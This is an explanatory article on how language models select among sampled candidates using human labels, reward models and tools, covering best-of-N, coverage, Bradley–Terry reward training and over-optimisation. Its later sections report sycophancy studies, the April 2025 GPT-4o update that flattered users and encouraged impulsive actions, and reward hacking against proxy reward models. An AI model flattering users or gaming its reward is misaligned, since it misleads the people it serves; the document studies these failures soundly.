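# How language models choose among candidate outputs using human labels, reward models and tool feedback

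## Sampling many answers and choosing one

A large language model is a program that continues text, and it often produces different responses to the same prompt, such as a question or an instruction. Developers use this variation by having the model generate several complete responses, called candidates. A selector, which may be a person, a rule or another program, then chooses one. This helps only if at least one candidate is good and the selector chooses a good one. A system can do well at generating good candidates but badly at choosing among them, or the reverse, and researchers measure the two abilities separately.

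### Why one prompt gives many answers

A language model writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. An early draw can change everything after it. For example, a solution that opens by setting up coordinates will not look much like one that opens with a diagram. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) accordingly defines a language model as a mapping from prompts to probability distributions over whole responses, and a candidate is one draw from that distribution.

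A setting called temperature controls how spread out the draws are. The software divides every score by the temperature T before converting the scores to probabilities. This is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so that they sum to one. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at T = 1. These become about 78%, 20% and 2% at T = 0.5, and about 47%, 33% and 19% at T = 2. Near zero, the model almost always writes its most likely token, so the candidates are nearly identical and choosing among them makes little difference. High temperatures produce more varied candidates but also more mistakes.

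No formula gives the right temperature. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, tested the open model gpt-oss-120b on 50 olympiad-level mathematics problems. The model scored 38 at a temperature of 0.5, 40 at 0.8, an average of 39.3 at 1.0 and 37 at 1.2. Nitarach calls 1.0 the optimum, but these figures hardly support that. Only the 1.0 setting was run more than once, and its 21 runs had a standard deviation of 1.7 points, so most of the differences could be luck.

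### What the choice is for, and what it can rest on

A system can choose a candidate to return to the user, or a developer can choose candidates to train the model on. When the system is answering a user, the selector has to work quickly on every new question, without an answer key. Selection for training happens in advance, often on problems whose answers the developer already knows. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) describes a common training method, rejection sampling fine-tuning, in which developers keep only the samples that lead to correct solutions and train on those. A bad choice in training can do more harm than a bad choice of a single answer, because the model can learn to repeat the error.

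For either use, the selector needs a signal of quality, and the oldest source is people. A person compares two candidates and records which is better, and this record is called a preference label. People are slow and costly, and even experts make mistakes. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov et al., 2025), thirteen judges graded more than 5,000 proofs written by language models. All the judges were former contestants in the International Mathematical Olympiad or finalists in their countries' selection for it. When two judges graded the same proof, they agreed 90.4% of the time, which implies an error rate of about 5% per judge if their errors were independent.

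Scoring answers with a trained model takes less work than having people rate them. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs a number, and developers usually train it on preference labels so that it gives higher numbers to the responses people prefer. A judge model is a language model that writes an assessment and then a verdict. Both work on almost any kind of text, but their judgments are noisy. Tools are much more reliable. A test suite runs a program, and a proof checker such as Lean confirms or rejects each step of a formal proof. However, most questions have no such tool, and a simple rule can reject a correct answer because of its wording. V and colleagues give the example of a rule that fails to match "2 hours" with "120 minutes".

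The last source is the model itself. A majority vote, also called self-consistency, returns the most common final answer among the candidates. Alternatively, the developer can prompt the model to check its own work. Neither method needs a label, a separate reward model or a tool to make the choice.

The simplest way to use a numerical score is best-of-N, which draws N candidates independently, scores each one, and returns the one with the highest score. Returns diminish quickly as N grows. This is easiest to see by converting each score to its percentile among all the responses the model might give to that prompt, a conversion Jacobson and colleagues use for another purpose. A single response is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 100, so the best of N lands on average at N/(N+1) of that range. One candidate averages the 50th percentile, four average the 80th, and nine average the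 90th, but averaging the 99th takes 99 candidates. The computer can generate all of them in parallel, though the batch finishes only when the longest response does. These percentiles rank responses by the reward model's scores, so a response at the 99th percentile may not be one of the best.

### Coverage, and the gap below it

Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one candidate is correct. Researchers also write it as pass@k, where k is the number of candidates per problem. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026), a critical review of scaling evidence, traces the notation's popularity to work on code generation by Chen and colleagues in 2021.

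If a model solves a problem 20% of the time, the chance that ten independent candidates all fail is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so the chance that at least one is right is about 89%. This chance, called coverage, is 1 − (1 − p)^k for k candidates, where p is the success rate of one sample. But a candidate picked at random from the ten is still right only 20% of the time, so the user gets no better an answer than from a single sample, despite ten times the computation.

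In practice nobody knows p. An experimenter draws N samples, finds that c are correct, and has to estimate pass@k from that. Putting c/N in place of p gives an estimate that is too low on average, because the curve flattens as p rises and overestimates of p therefore add less than underestimates take away. The standard estimator counts instead:

pass@k = 1 − C(N−c, k) / C(N, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. There are C(N, k) sets of k samples, and C(N−c, k) of them contain only wrong ones, so C(N−c, k)/C(N, k) is the chance that a random set of k contains no correct sample. With ten samples, two of them correct, and k = 5, the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 78%, while the naive formula gives 67%. If fewer than k samples are wrong, every set contains a correct one and the estimate is 1. The experimenter then averages the estimates over all the problems.

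Single-sample accuracy and coverage at a large budget can move in opposite directions. Suppose Model A solves each of two problems 20% of the time, while Model B solves one of them 50% of the time and never solves the other. On a single attempt, B is ahead, 25% to 20%. With ten attempts, A reaches 89% and B reaches only 50%. For this reason, *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), a study of models trained with automatically checked rewards, reports the whole curve from 1 to 256 samples.

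Guessing also raises coverage. On a four-option multiple-choice question, ten blind guesses will include the correct answer 94% of the time. Coverage is therefore informative about ability only where lucky guesses are rare, as the research organisation Epoch AI explains in *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025). They are rare on FrontierMath, its mathematics benchmark, because the answers are mostly large integers or complicated symbolic expressions.

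What the user receives also depends on the selector. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) defines the generation-verification gap as coverage minus the accuracy of the selected candidates. In the example of a random pick from ten samples, the gap is 89 − 20 = 69 percentage points. A perfect selector would reduce it to zero, the minimum for any selector limited to the existing candidates. (*The Future of Facts* (2026) uses the same phrase for whether models are better at checking answers than at producing them.) The accuracy of returned answers also equals coverage multiplied by the selector's hit rate on problems where a correct candidate exists. The 2026 review argues for measuring all three, since one cannot tell from accuracy alone whether the generator or the selector is at fault.

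More sampling cannot, in general, make up for a poor selector. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) proves this with a small example in which a model proposes each of M possible steps equally often. All but one of the steps are sound, and the selector isn't told which one is bad. The samples look the same whichever step is bad, so a million of them carry no more information about it than ten. The selector needs evidence about the quality of a step, and how often the model proposes the step provides none here.

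### The Large Language Monkeys experiment

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how often repeated sampling produces a correct answer and how well that answer can be picked out, at a scale few had tried. The title alludes to the monkeys who, typing at random forever, eventually produce any given text. Any model that gives every sequence some probability will likewise solve every problem at least once with unlimited samples, so the interesting question is how many it solves with an affordable number.

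The experiments used five sets of problems. Three had automatic checks: 130 mathematics problems stated in Lean, 140 competitive programming problems with hidden test cases, and SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real GitHub issues (bug reports and requests) that the model must resolve by editing a code repository so that its tests pass. The other two sets were 128 random problems each from GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems, and the harder MATH. These had answer keys for grading but no tool that could pick out a correct solution. The main models were Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, with 10,000 samples per problem. On SWE-bench Lite, where one sample is a whole session of reading and editing files, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct made 250 attempts per issue.

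Coverage rose on all five tasks, often in a nearly straight line against the logarithm of the number of samples. A power law for the logarithm of coverage, c ≈ exp(a·k^b), fitted most of the curves but fitted some of the Lean results poorly. On SWE-bench Lite, the share of solved issues rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, above the best single-attempt result at the time, 43%. Repeated sampling could also cost less. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.62% of issues for about $11 in total, compared with 24% for $39 with one attempt per issue from GPT-4o and 26.7% for $51 with one from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

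All of these SWE-bench figures relied on the benchmark's own tests to select answers. The 56% is therefore coverage. A programmer could turn it into accuracy only by already having tests that identify a correct fix, and such tests often don't exist for a new bug. Even the benchmark's tests gave inconsistent results on the same code for 11.3% of issues.

MATH had no tests for checking candidates, so Brown and colleagues tried a majority vote, best-of-N with a reward model, and a vote that weights each candidate by its reward score. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. The largest improvement by any selector over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%. With 10,000 samples, the model had produced a correct answer for 126 of the 128 problems, but that selector returned it for only 53.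 Among problems with at least one correct candidate, the selector's success rate fell from 49% to 42%, because the extra samples added problems whose correct answers were too rare to win a vote.

If the rare correct answers were lucky guesses after unsound reasoning, no selector could have told them from the wrong ones. To test this, the researchers read 105 chains of reasoning behind correct GSM8K answers from the 8B model and judged 96 of them sound. On the hardest problems, 11 of 15 were sound, and three of the other four came from a question with a wrong answer key. This is fair evidence that a better selector would have had sound reasoning to select, at least on grade-school problems. Pythia-160M, a tiny model that solves 0.27% of the MATH problems in one attempt, solved 57% of them at least once in 10,000 attempts. The evidence for MATH is weaker because luck with short answers probably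 contributed to that result.

### The gap on newer models

These results are from 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced the ones tested. Many of the newer models are reasoning models, which write out their working at length before answering. The gap seems narrower for them, but it remains. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) gave three open reasoning models 150 questions from recent mathematics contests and drew 16 responses to each question. The majority vote was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one response was correct 87.7% of the time, a gap of 9.3 points.

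The makeup of the remaining errors has also changed. When the vote was wrong, the 16 responses included a correct answer in only 43% of cases (95% confidence interval 32% to 56%). The corresponding share for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, calculated from the published figures, is about 71% at 100 samples and 97% at 10,000. The comparison is loose because the questions and sample counts differ. Still, with 16 samples, a perfect selector would probably have left more than half of the newer models' errors uncorrected, and only a model that produced different candidates could have fixed those.

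Nitarach's runs also suggest that selection loses correct answers, though the size of the loss is unclear. A vote over eight attempts by gpt-oss-120b averaged 39.3 correct out of 50, and the best run reached 42. The competition's hosts put the same model's coverage at about 45.5 with 20 samples and about 49 with 100. Nitarach reports a six-point selection loss between the best run and the 20-sample figure, but that gap is 3.5 points. The gap is about six only when measured from the average. Selection doesn't account for the whole gap, because the vote used eight attempts and the coverage figure used 20.

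Coverage does not always keep climbing with more runs, and the near-straight lines of 2024 evidently do not extend to every model and problem set. Epoch AI ran GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, 32 times on the FrontierMath problems as they stood that October. The share solved at least once rose from 29% to 46%, but going from one run to two added 5.4 percentage points, while going from 16 to 32 added only 1.5. GPT-5 then got 100 more tries at each of ten problems it had failed on every run, and it solved none of them.

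Even when coverage keeps rising, a weak selector can gain almost nothing from it. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) reports that on 441 hard problems, going from 8 to 16 samples raised coverage from 60.32% to 68.93%, but a learned selector's score rose only from 37.87% to 37.99%.

A better selector can close much of the gap between majority voting and coverage. Saad-Falcon and colleagues drew 100 responses per question from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a non-reasoning model, and used a method called Weaver to combine scores from 33 reward models and judge models. Weaver estimates each scorer's accuracy, largely from how the scorers agree with one another, and gives more weight to the more accurate ones. Averaged over four benchmarks, majority voting scored 72.2% and Weaver 87.7%, while coverage was 91.9%. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple choice, where guessing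 inflates coverage. Running all the scorers took a lot of computation, but a small model trained to imitate them kept most of the gain.

Choosing among written proofs is harder because they usually have no short final answer to vote on. When Dekoninck and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini write eight proofs per problem, standard selection methods raised the share of correct proofs from 26% to 36%, and a method that ranked the proofs against each other raised it to 47%. How finely proofs are graded can matter as much as the number of candidates. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) compared methods for selecting among 16 proofs by OpenAI's o3 for each of 29 problems, using human experts' grades to determine the best possible score. An ensemble of evaluators that graded on a fine scale came close to that score, while evaluators that could only pass or fail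 a proof fell well short of it.

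## People comparing summaries and web answers

Unlike a mathematics problem, a summary has no answer key, so two careful readers can disagree about which of two summaries is better without either being wrong. Two OpenAI studies showed how to build a selector for this kind of writing. In both, people compared pairs of outputs, and the researchers trained a reward model on these preference labels.

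### Summaries of Reddit posts

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, wanted a model that could summarise posts from the discussion site Reddit in fewer than 48 tokens. They began with models trained to imitate the summaries that the posts' writers had added. This training gives bad human summaries as much credit as good ones, and it penalises an invented fact no more than an unusual synonym. ROUGE, an automatic measure that counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary, was little help either. It agreed with people about 57% of the time on the imitation models' summaries, and about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from models the team later trained with human feedback.

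The team therefore hired people to compare summaries of the same post. A labeller first read both summaries without seeing the post and wrote down what each seemed to mean, because someone who already knows the story may not notice that a summary is ambiguous. Then the labeller read the post and marked on a nine-point scale which summary was better and how sure they were. The instructions gave most weight to capturing the essence of the post, then to clarity and accuracy, and least to matching the post's style. The published dataset holds 64,832 comparisons. Producing it took thousands of hours, in which the researchers trained the labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the weakest performers.

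Two labellers picked the same summary only 72% of the time, where random choice would give 50%. On a subset of pairs that the researchers also labelled, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time. The researchers, who had written the instructions, agreed with one another 73% of the time, give or take four points, which is about as often as the labellers did. Agreement ranged from about 65% on the hardest pairs to 85% on the easiest. Researchers who had discussed a pair agreed about 95% of the time.

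Much of this disagreement looks like random noise. If every label were an independent attempt at a right answer, 72% agreement would mean each label is right about 83% of the time. The majority of three such labels should then match a researcher who is also right 83% of the time in about 78% of cases. When Stiennon and colleagues took the majority of three labels, agreement was 77%. They still usually collected one label per pair, to cover more pairs in the same hours of work. More labels per pair can average out random noise, but they can't remove a bias that most labellers share.

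### From labels to scores

The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, connects preference labels to a reward model's scores. It makes the probability that A beats B depend only on the difference between their scores, r_A and r_B:

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The function σ is called the logistic function. Equal scores give 50%. Scores of 1.2 and 0.2 differ by 1, which gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%.

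To make a reward model, developers usually take a language model, remove the layer that produces token probabilities and put in its place a layer that outputs a single number. They then adjust the whole network to minimise a loss, a measure of how badly its scores predict the labels:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), averaged over all labelled pairs

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the response the labeller chose and y_l is the one they rejected. If the chosen summary scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.2, the loss is 0.31; if the scores are reversed, it is 1.31. Each training step pushes the chosen response's score up and the rejected one's down. The strength of the push equals the probability the model had given to the wrong outcome. This probability is 27% in the first case and 73% in the second, so the model learns most from pairs it has ranked wrongly.

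Disagreement among labellers also affects how far apart the reward model should score two answers. If people choose A over B in 73% of comparisons, the average loss is lowest when A's score is about 1 higher. If they always chose A, the loss would keep falling however wide the gap became. When each pair has only one label, the reward model has to learn these proportions from many similar pairs.

Only differences between scores for the same prompt are meaningful. Adding 5 to the score of every possible summary of one post changes none of these differences, so the loss stays the same. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe this as a general limit on what one can learn from comparisons. A summary that scores 3 for one post is not necessarily better than a summary that scores 1 for another, because no labeller compared them. This does not affect best-of-N,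 which ranks candidates for a single prompt, but it makes a rule such as "show only answers that score above zero" unreliable. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero, but a single shift for all posts cannot make scores comparable between posts.

Giving each response one score also assumes there is one ranking to learn. Suppose half the labellers always prefer a short summary and the other half always prefer a long one. The loss is lowest when the two summaries have equal scores, which is also what the model would learn if everyone found them equally good.

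### How the summaries fared

Stiennon and colleagues used the reward model mainly for reinforcement learning, which adjusts the summarising model so that it writes highly scored outputs more often. Labellers then compared model summaries with those the Reddit users had written. They preferred the summaries of a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) 61% of the time, but those of an imitation-trained model about ten times larger only 43% of the time. In a separate rating, labellers gave the top mark for overall quality to 45% of the summaries from a feedback-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters, 20% of those from an imitation-trained model of the same size and 23% of the human-written ones.

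The feedback-trained models wrote longer summaries, which accounted for about a third of the 6.7-billion-parameter model's advantage over the one trained by imitation. After an adjustment for length, labellers still preferred that model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time.

The reward model also had a stronger bias towards longer summaries than people did. Labellers made small edits that improved a summary, and the researchers checked whether the reward model scored the edited version higher. It did so for 82.8% of all edits, while a separate group of people preferred the edited version 84.1% of the time. When the edit made the summary shorter, the figures fell to 62.6% for the reward model and 76.4% for people. Optimising hard against an early version of the reward model eventually made the summaries worse, a problem the next section covers.

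### Web answers with references

A labeller can check a summary against the post, but checking an answer to a factual question may require research. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) dealt with this by having the model supply its evidence. They trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 to operate a text-only web browser. The model could search, follow links, scroll and save quotations, and it then wrote a paragraph-length answer that cited them. Nearly all the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

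The labellers saw a question and two answers, each with its quotations. In the full seven-step procedure, a labeller flagged senseless questions, read one answer, rated how trustworthy its sources were and marked how well each claim was supported. The labeller then did the same for the other answer, compared the two on several qualities and gave an overall verdict. A claim counted as supported if a reliable quotation backed it or if it was common knowledge. Labellers did not have to investigate whether it was true. A comparison took about ten minutes on average. For most of the project, everything before the verdict was optional in nine out of ten comparisons. Training used only the verdict and treated a tie as an even chance of either answer winning.

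The project collected 21,548 comparisons and trained the final reward models on about 16,000 of them. Labellers agreed with one another 73% of the time and with the researchers 74% of the time. These figures are very close to those for summaries, but the counting rules differ. When one person called a tie and the other had a preference, Nakano and colleagues counted half an agreement, whereas Stiennon and colleagues left ties out. Five of the 56 contractors supplied about half of the project's data, so the reward models largely learned their preferences.

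The study also compared two ways of using the same reward model. Both started from a model with 175 billion parameters that had learned to browse by imitating about 6,000 human demonstrations. In best-of-64, this model researched the question afresh for each of 64 candidate answers, and the reward model was used to select the one with the highest score. Labellers preferred the selected answer to a single answer from the starting model 68% of the time. Reinforcement learning instead trained the model to score higher in one attempt. Labellers preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's 58% of the time. These preference rates correspond to advantages of 0.75 and 0.32 on the Bradley–Terry scale. If the scale's assumptions hold, best-of-64 would beat the reinforcement-learning model in about 61% of direct comparisons.

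Combining reinforcement learning with best-of-64 gave little improvement over best-of-64 alone. Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons why best-of-N did better than reinforcement learning. The web is unpredictable, and with 64 attempts the model can visit many more sites and compare what it finds afterwards. The reward model had also trained mostly on answers from imitation and best-of-N, so it may have been less reliable on answers from reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also needs careful tuning. These reasons are partly specific to the experiment, so the result does not show that best-of-N is better in general. Best-of-64 also requires 64 browsing sessions per question, whereas most of the computation for reinforcement learning happens before anyone asks a question. The researchers found reinforcement learning useful when less computation was available for each answer.

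In the final evaluation, labellers preferred the best-of-64 answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. For the Reddit comparison, the team removed the citations, hired new labellers and gave them only brief instructions, so that their judgements would be closer to those of ordinary readers. Nakano and colleagues still consider the comparison with the demonstrators more meaningful, because differences in style could reveal which answer came from Reddit and facts are hard to check without references. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, 75% of the system's answers were true and 54% were both true and informative, which was better than GPT-3 but worse than people.

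References made checking easier, but the model chose the evidence that the labeller saw. Nakano and colleagues warn that this rewards the model for cherry-picking sources that labellers will find convincing. They also tried 60 questions about conspiracy theories and misconceptions, worded in a sceptical, neutral or believing way. Questions that assumed the false belief was true seemed to get inaccurate answers more often, though the test was too small to be sure.

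### When agreement wins over accuracy

Labellers who largely agree with each other may still share a bias, which could be a preference for answers that confirm what the user already thinks. Researchers call the resulting model behaviour sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found it in all five of the assistants they tested, from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. When a user questioned its answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Anthropic's Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Meta's Llama 2.

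To find out whether preference labels encourage this, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's own training data. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as how truthful or assertive they were. The researchers then predicted the labels with a formula like Bradley–Terry's, but with a weighted sum of the features in place of the score difference. It predicted 71.3% of unseen labels correctly, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors, though no single feature changed a response's probability of winning by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also helped a response to win, so the two preferences conflict when the truth contradicts the user.

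The researchers used 266 misconceptions to test whether the reward model behind Claude 2 would favor agreement over accuracy. For each one, a user stated the false belief and asked for a comment. The possible replies were a flattering answer that agreed, a bare correction, and a correction with an explanation. The reward model scored the flattering answer above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction highest, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the flattering answer above the explained correction 45% of the time.

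Five crowd workers judged each pair. They also tended to prefer the explained correction to the flattering answer, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They did not hold the false beliefs themselves, so they had no personal reason to enjoy the agreement, and they could not check facts online. Their mistakes therefore show mainly that people find it hard to recognise a persuasive falsehood. The test was deliberately severe, since each flattering answer was the one that another reward model rated highest out of 4,096 attempts.

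Another experiment tested how well such a reward model selects answers. The researchers prompted a model to be sycophantic, drew 4,096 candidates for each misconception and let the Claude 2 reward model choose. For the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the chosen answers were sycophantic. A perfect selector would have chosen sycophantic answers about 25% of the time, so the gap between coverage and selection was about 50 percentage points.

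Labels are probably only part of the cause. Some forms of sycophancy increased while Anthropic trained Claude 2 against this reward model, but sycophancy was already present before that stage began. In another of Sharma and colleagues' tests, using the same reward model to choose the best of up to 32 ordinary candidates reduced two of three measures of sycophancy. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured 13 versions of open models from different training stages. Dropping an answer when the user objects was largely absent from models that had only learned to predict text, but it appeared in every version with further training. That training includes imitating example answers as well as learning from preference labels, so the pattern alone doesn't show which is responsible.

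Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that research on sycophancy has not tested how people perceive the answers that researchers call sycophantic. Sharma and colleagues asked people which answer they preferred, which does not show whether an answer struck them as flattery.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The updated model flattered users, affirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

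In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gave a fuller account. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, and the update had added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believed the update's changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It said user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable responses and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

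Unlike the labelers in the two earlier studies, a user who clicks thumbs-up is rating an answer to their own question, with no alternative beside it and no instructions about accuracy. A user with a false belief may therefore reward an answer for confirming it. But OpenAI called its account an early assessment and published no measurement of how much the buttons contributed. The update also made other changes, including to how the model used its memory of past conversations, and the company thought each change may have played a part.

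The release checks missed the problem partly because they relied on similar evidence. OpenAI had tested the update with a small number of users, who seemed to like it, using measures that included thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences. Such a test can't reveal that a model has become too agreeable if agreeable answers raise the ratings. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release and decided to launch based on the users' reactions. It later called this the wrong decision and said that it would add sycophancy tests and let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the numbers looked good.

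### Getting better labels

Clear instructions and close contact with labellers can prevent some errors. In an earlier summarisation project, labellers gave high ratings to summaries that the researchers thought were poor, so Stiennon and colleagues trained their labellers and gave them feedback. Their labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, which suggests that these measures helped, though there was no comparison without them. Instructions can also help a reward model. The Claude 2 reward model selected less sycophantic responses when Sharma and colleagues put a request for truthful answers before the conversation it was scoring.

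Expert labellers could catch falsehoods that convince other people. Sharma and colleagues argue that developers need more than the unaided judgments of non-experts, and the expert testers who doubted the GPT-4o update noticed what ratings missed. Neither is a controlled comparison of expert and non-expert labels. Experts are also expensive, so it is important not to waste their time on uninformative comparisons.

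In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) propose a way to choose which pairs people should label. Suppose a reward model estimates that the score difference for one pair lies between 0.5 and 3, and for another between −0.2 and 0.3. Their method would select the second pair, because its range includes zero and its winner is therefore unknown. Many existing methods would select the first pair because its estimate is much less precise, even though its whole range is above zero and its winner is already clear. They report more accurate reward models and better best-of-N results for a given number of labels.

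People also tend to disagree about close pairs, so a single label on one is less reliable. The method assumes that the labels come from one true set of preferences, which it is designed to learn quickly. If the labellers favour flattering answers, it would also learn that preference from fewer labels.

People and models can also share the labelling. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million preference pairs and trained reward models on 26 million of them. They began with eight rounds on about a million pairs. People carefully labelled a small set, using search engines to check facts and a language model to test code by running it. The researchers compared the current reward model's rankings with these labels and looked for similar new pairs, adding more where the model had done worse. They added eight for a pair it had ranked wrongly, but only one for a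 pair it had ranked correctly with 90% confidence. Several language models then labelled the new pairs by vote, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples. After these rounds, language models and reward models processed the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human labelling.

One of the resulting reward models, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 79.3 on seven benchmarks. The best earlier open reward model in the comparison had 70 billion parameters and averaged 73.8. The new model scored 70.6 against the earlier model's 64.2 on a benchmark of real human preferences, and 75.1 against 64.4 on a companion benchmark of objective correctness. The larger gain on correctness suggests that the new labels taught the model more than people's tastes. However, the automatic stage keeps a pair without relabelling when the reward model already assigns high confidence to the existing label,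 so a mistake shared by the label and the reward model stays in the training data.

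## When a higher reward score means a worse answer

Stiennon and colleagues found that optimising hard against an early reward model eventually made their summaries worse. Researchers call this over-optimisation, or reward hacking. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Studying it with human judges is expensive, because they have to judge new outputs at every level of optimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model instead.

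### The gold-model experiment

Gao and colleagues used a reward model as a stand-in for human judgment. The model had 6 billion parameters, and OpenAI had trained it on human preferences. They treated its scores as the truth and called it the gold model. A language model wrote pairs of responses to a wide range of instructions, and the gold model labelled the response it scored higher as the preferred one. Of the 100,000 comparisons produced this way, the team set aside 10% for testing and used the rest to train smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then chose responses by proxy score and checked the gold scores of the chosen responses. Gold scores took very little computation, so the team could run best-of-N with as many as 60,000 candidates.

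On average, the selected answers' proxy scores kept rising as the number of candidates grew, while their gold scores rose at first and then fell. Results for individual prompts were less regular. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a 12-million-parameter proxy selected "A sponge" from 10 candidates, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. From 100 candidates, it selected a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. From 30,000 candidates, it selected a description of a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55.

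The gold model therefore rated the pothole answer above the right one. The experiment treats the gold model's ratings as correct by definition, so its results measure the damage done when a proxy fails to imitate the gold model, but not when the gold model fails to reflect what people want. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their design.

### How far selection moves a model

Gao and colleagues used KL divergence to measure different amounts of selection on one scale. Each response has a ratio, which is its probability with selection divided by its probability in ordinary sampling. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the responses that selection returns, and its unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural. If selection changes nothing, every ratio is 1 and the divergence is zero. If selection keeps only responses that together had one tenth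 of the original probability, each becomes ten times likelier, and the divergence is log 10, or 2.3 nats.

The usual figure for best-of-N is:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

The formula follows from the percentile scale used earlier, on which a single response is equally likely to fall anywhere. If u is the percentile written as a number between 0 and 1, the best of N responses has density N·u^(N−1), because any of the N can be the best and the other N − 1 must all fall below it. The logarithm of this density is log N + (N − 1) log u. For the best response, log u averages −1/N, so the logarithm of the density averages log N − (N − 1)/N. This is about 3.17 nats for best-of-64, 5.9 for best-of-1,000 and 10 for best-of-60,000.

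*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula, which many papers treat as exact, is only an upper bound. Suppose a model answers "yes" or "no" equally often and the selector always favours "yes". Selection can at most double the probability of "yes", so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large N becomes. The formula gives 3.17 nats at N = 64 and keeps growing with N. It is nearly exact when the model is unlikely to write the same response twice. If no response has a probability above one in a million, the paper's bound on the error is below 0.01 nats at N = 64. The formula is therefore more reliable for long free-form answers than for short ones.

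### The curve and its peak

Gao and colleagues found that a simple curve described the average gold score under best-of-N, with d as the square root of the KL divergence:

R(d) = d(α − βd)

R is the gain over an ordinary response. The coefficient α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how fast further selection erodes the gain. The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the gain peaks at distance d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) At d = α/β, the gain is back to zero.

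With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks at 1 when d = 2, or 4 nats, which best-of-N reaches with about 147 candidates. The gain is still 0.95 with 1,000 candidates and 0.66 with 60,000, and it falls to zero at about 24 million. The decline is slow because d grows only with the square root of log N, so a developer who samples two or three times as many candidates as the peak requires loses little.

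The team chose this curve after seeing results up to N = 1,000 and then ran the experiment up to N = 60,000, where the curve still fit well. This is stronger evidence for the curve than if the team had fitted it to all the data afterwards.

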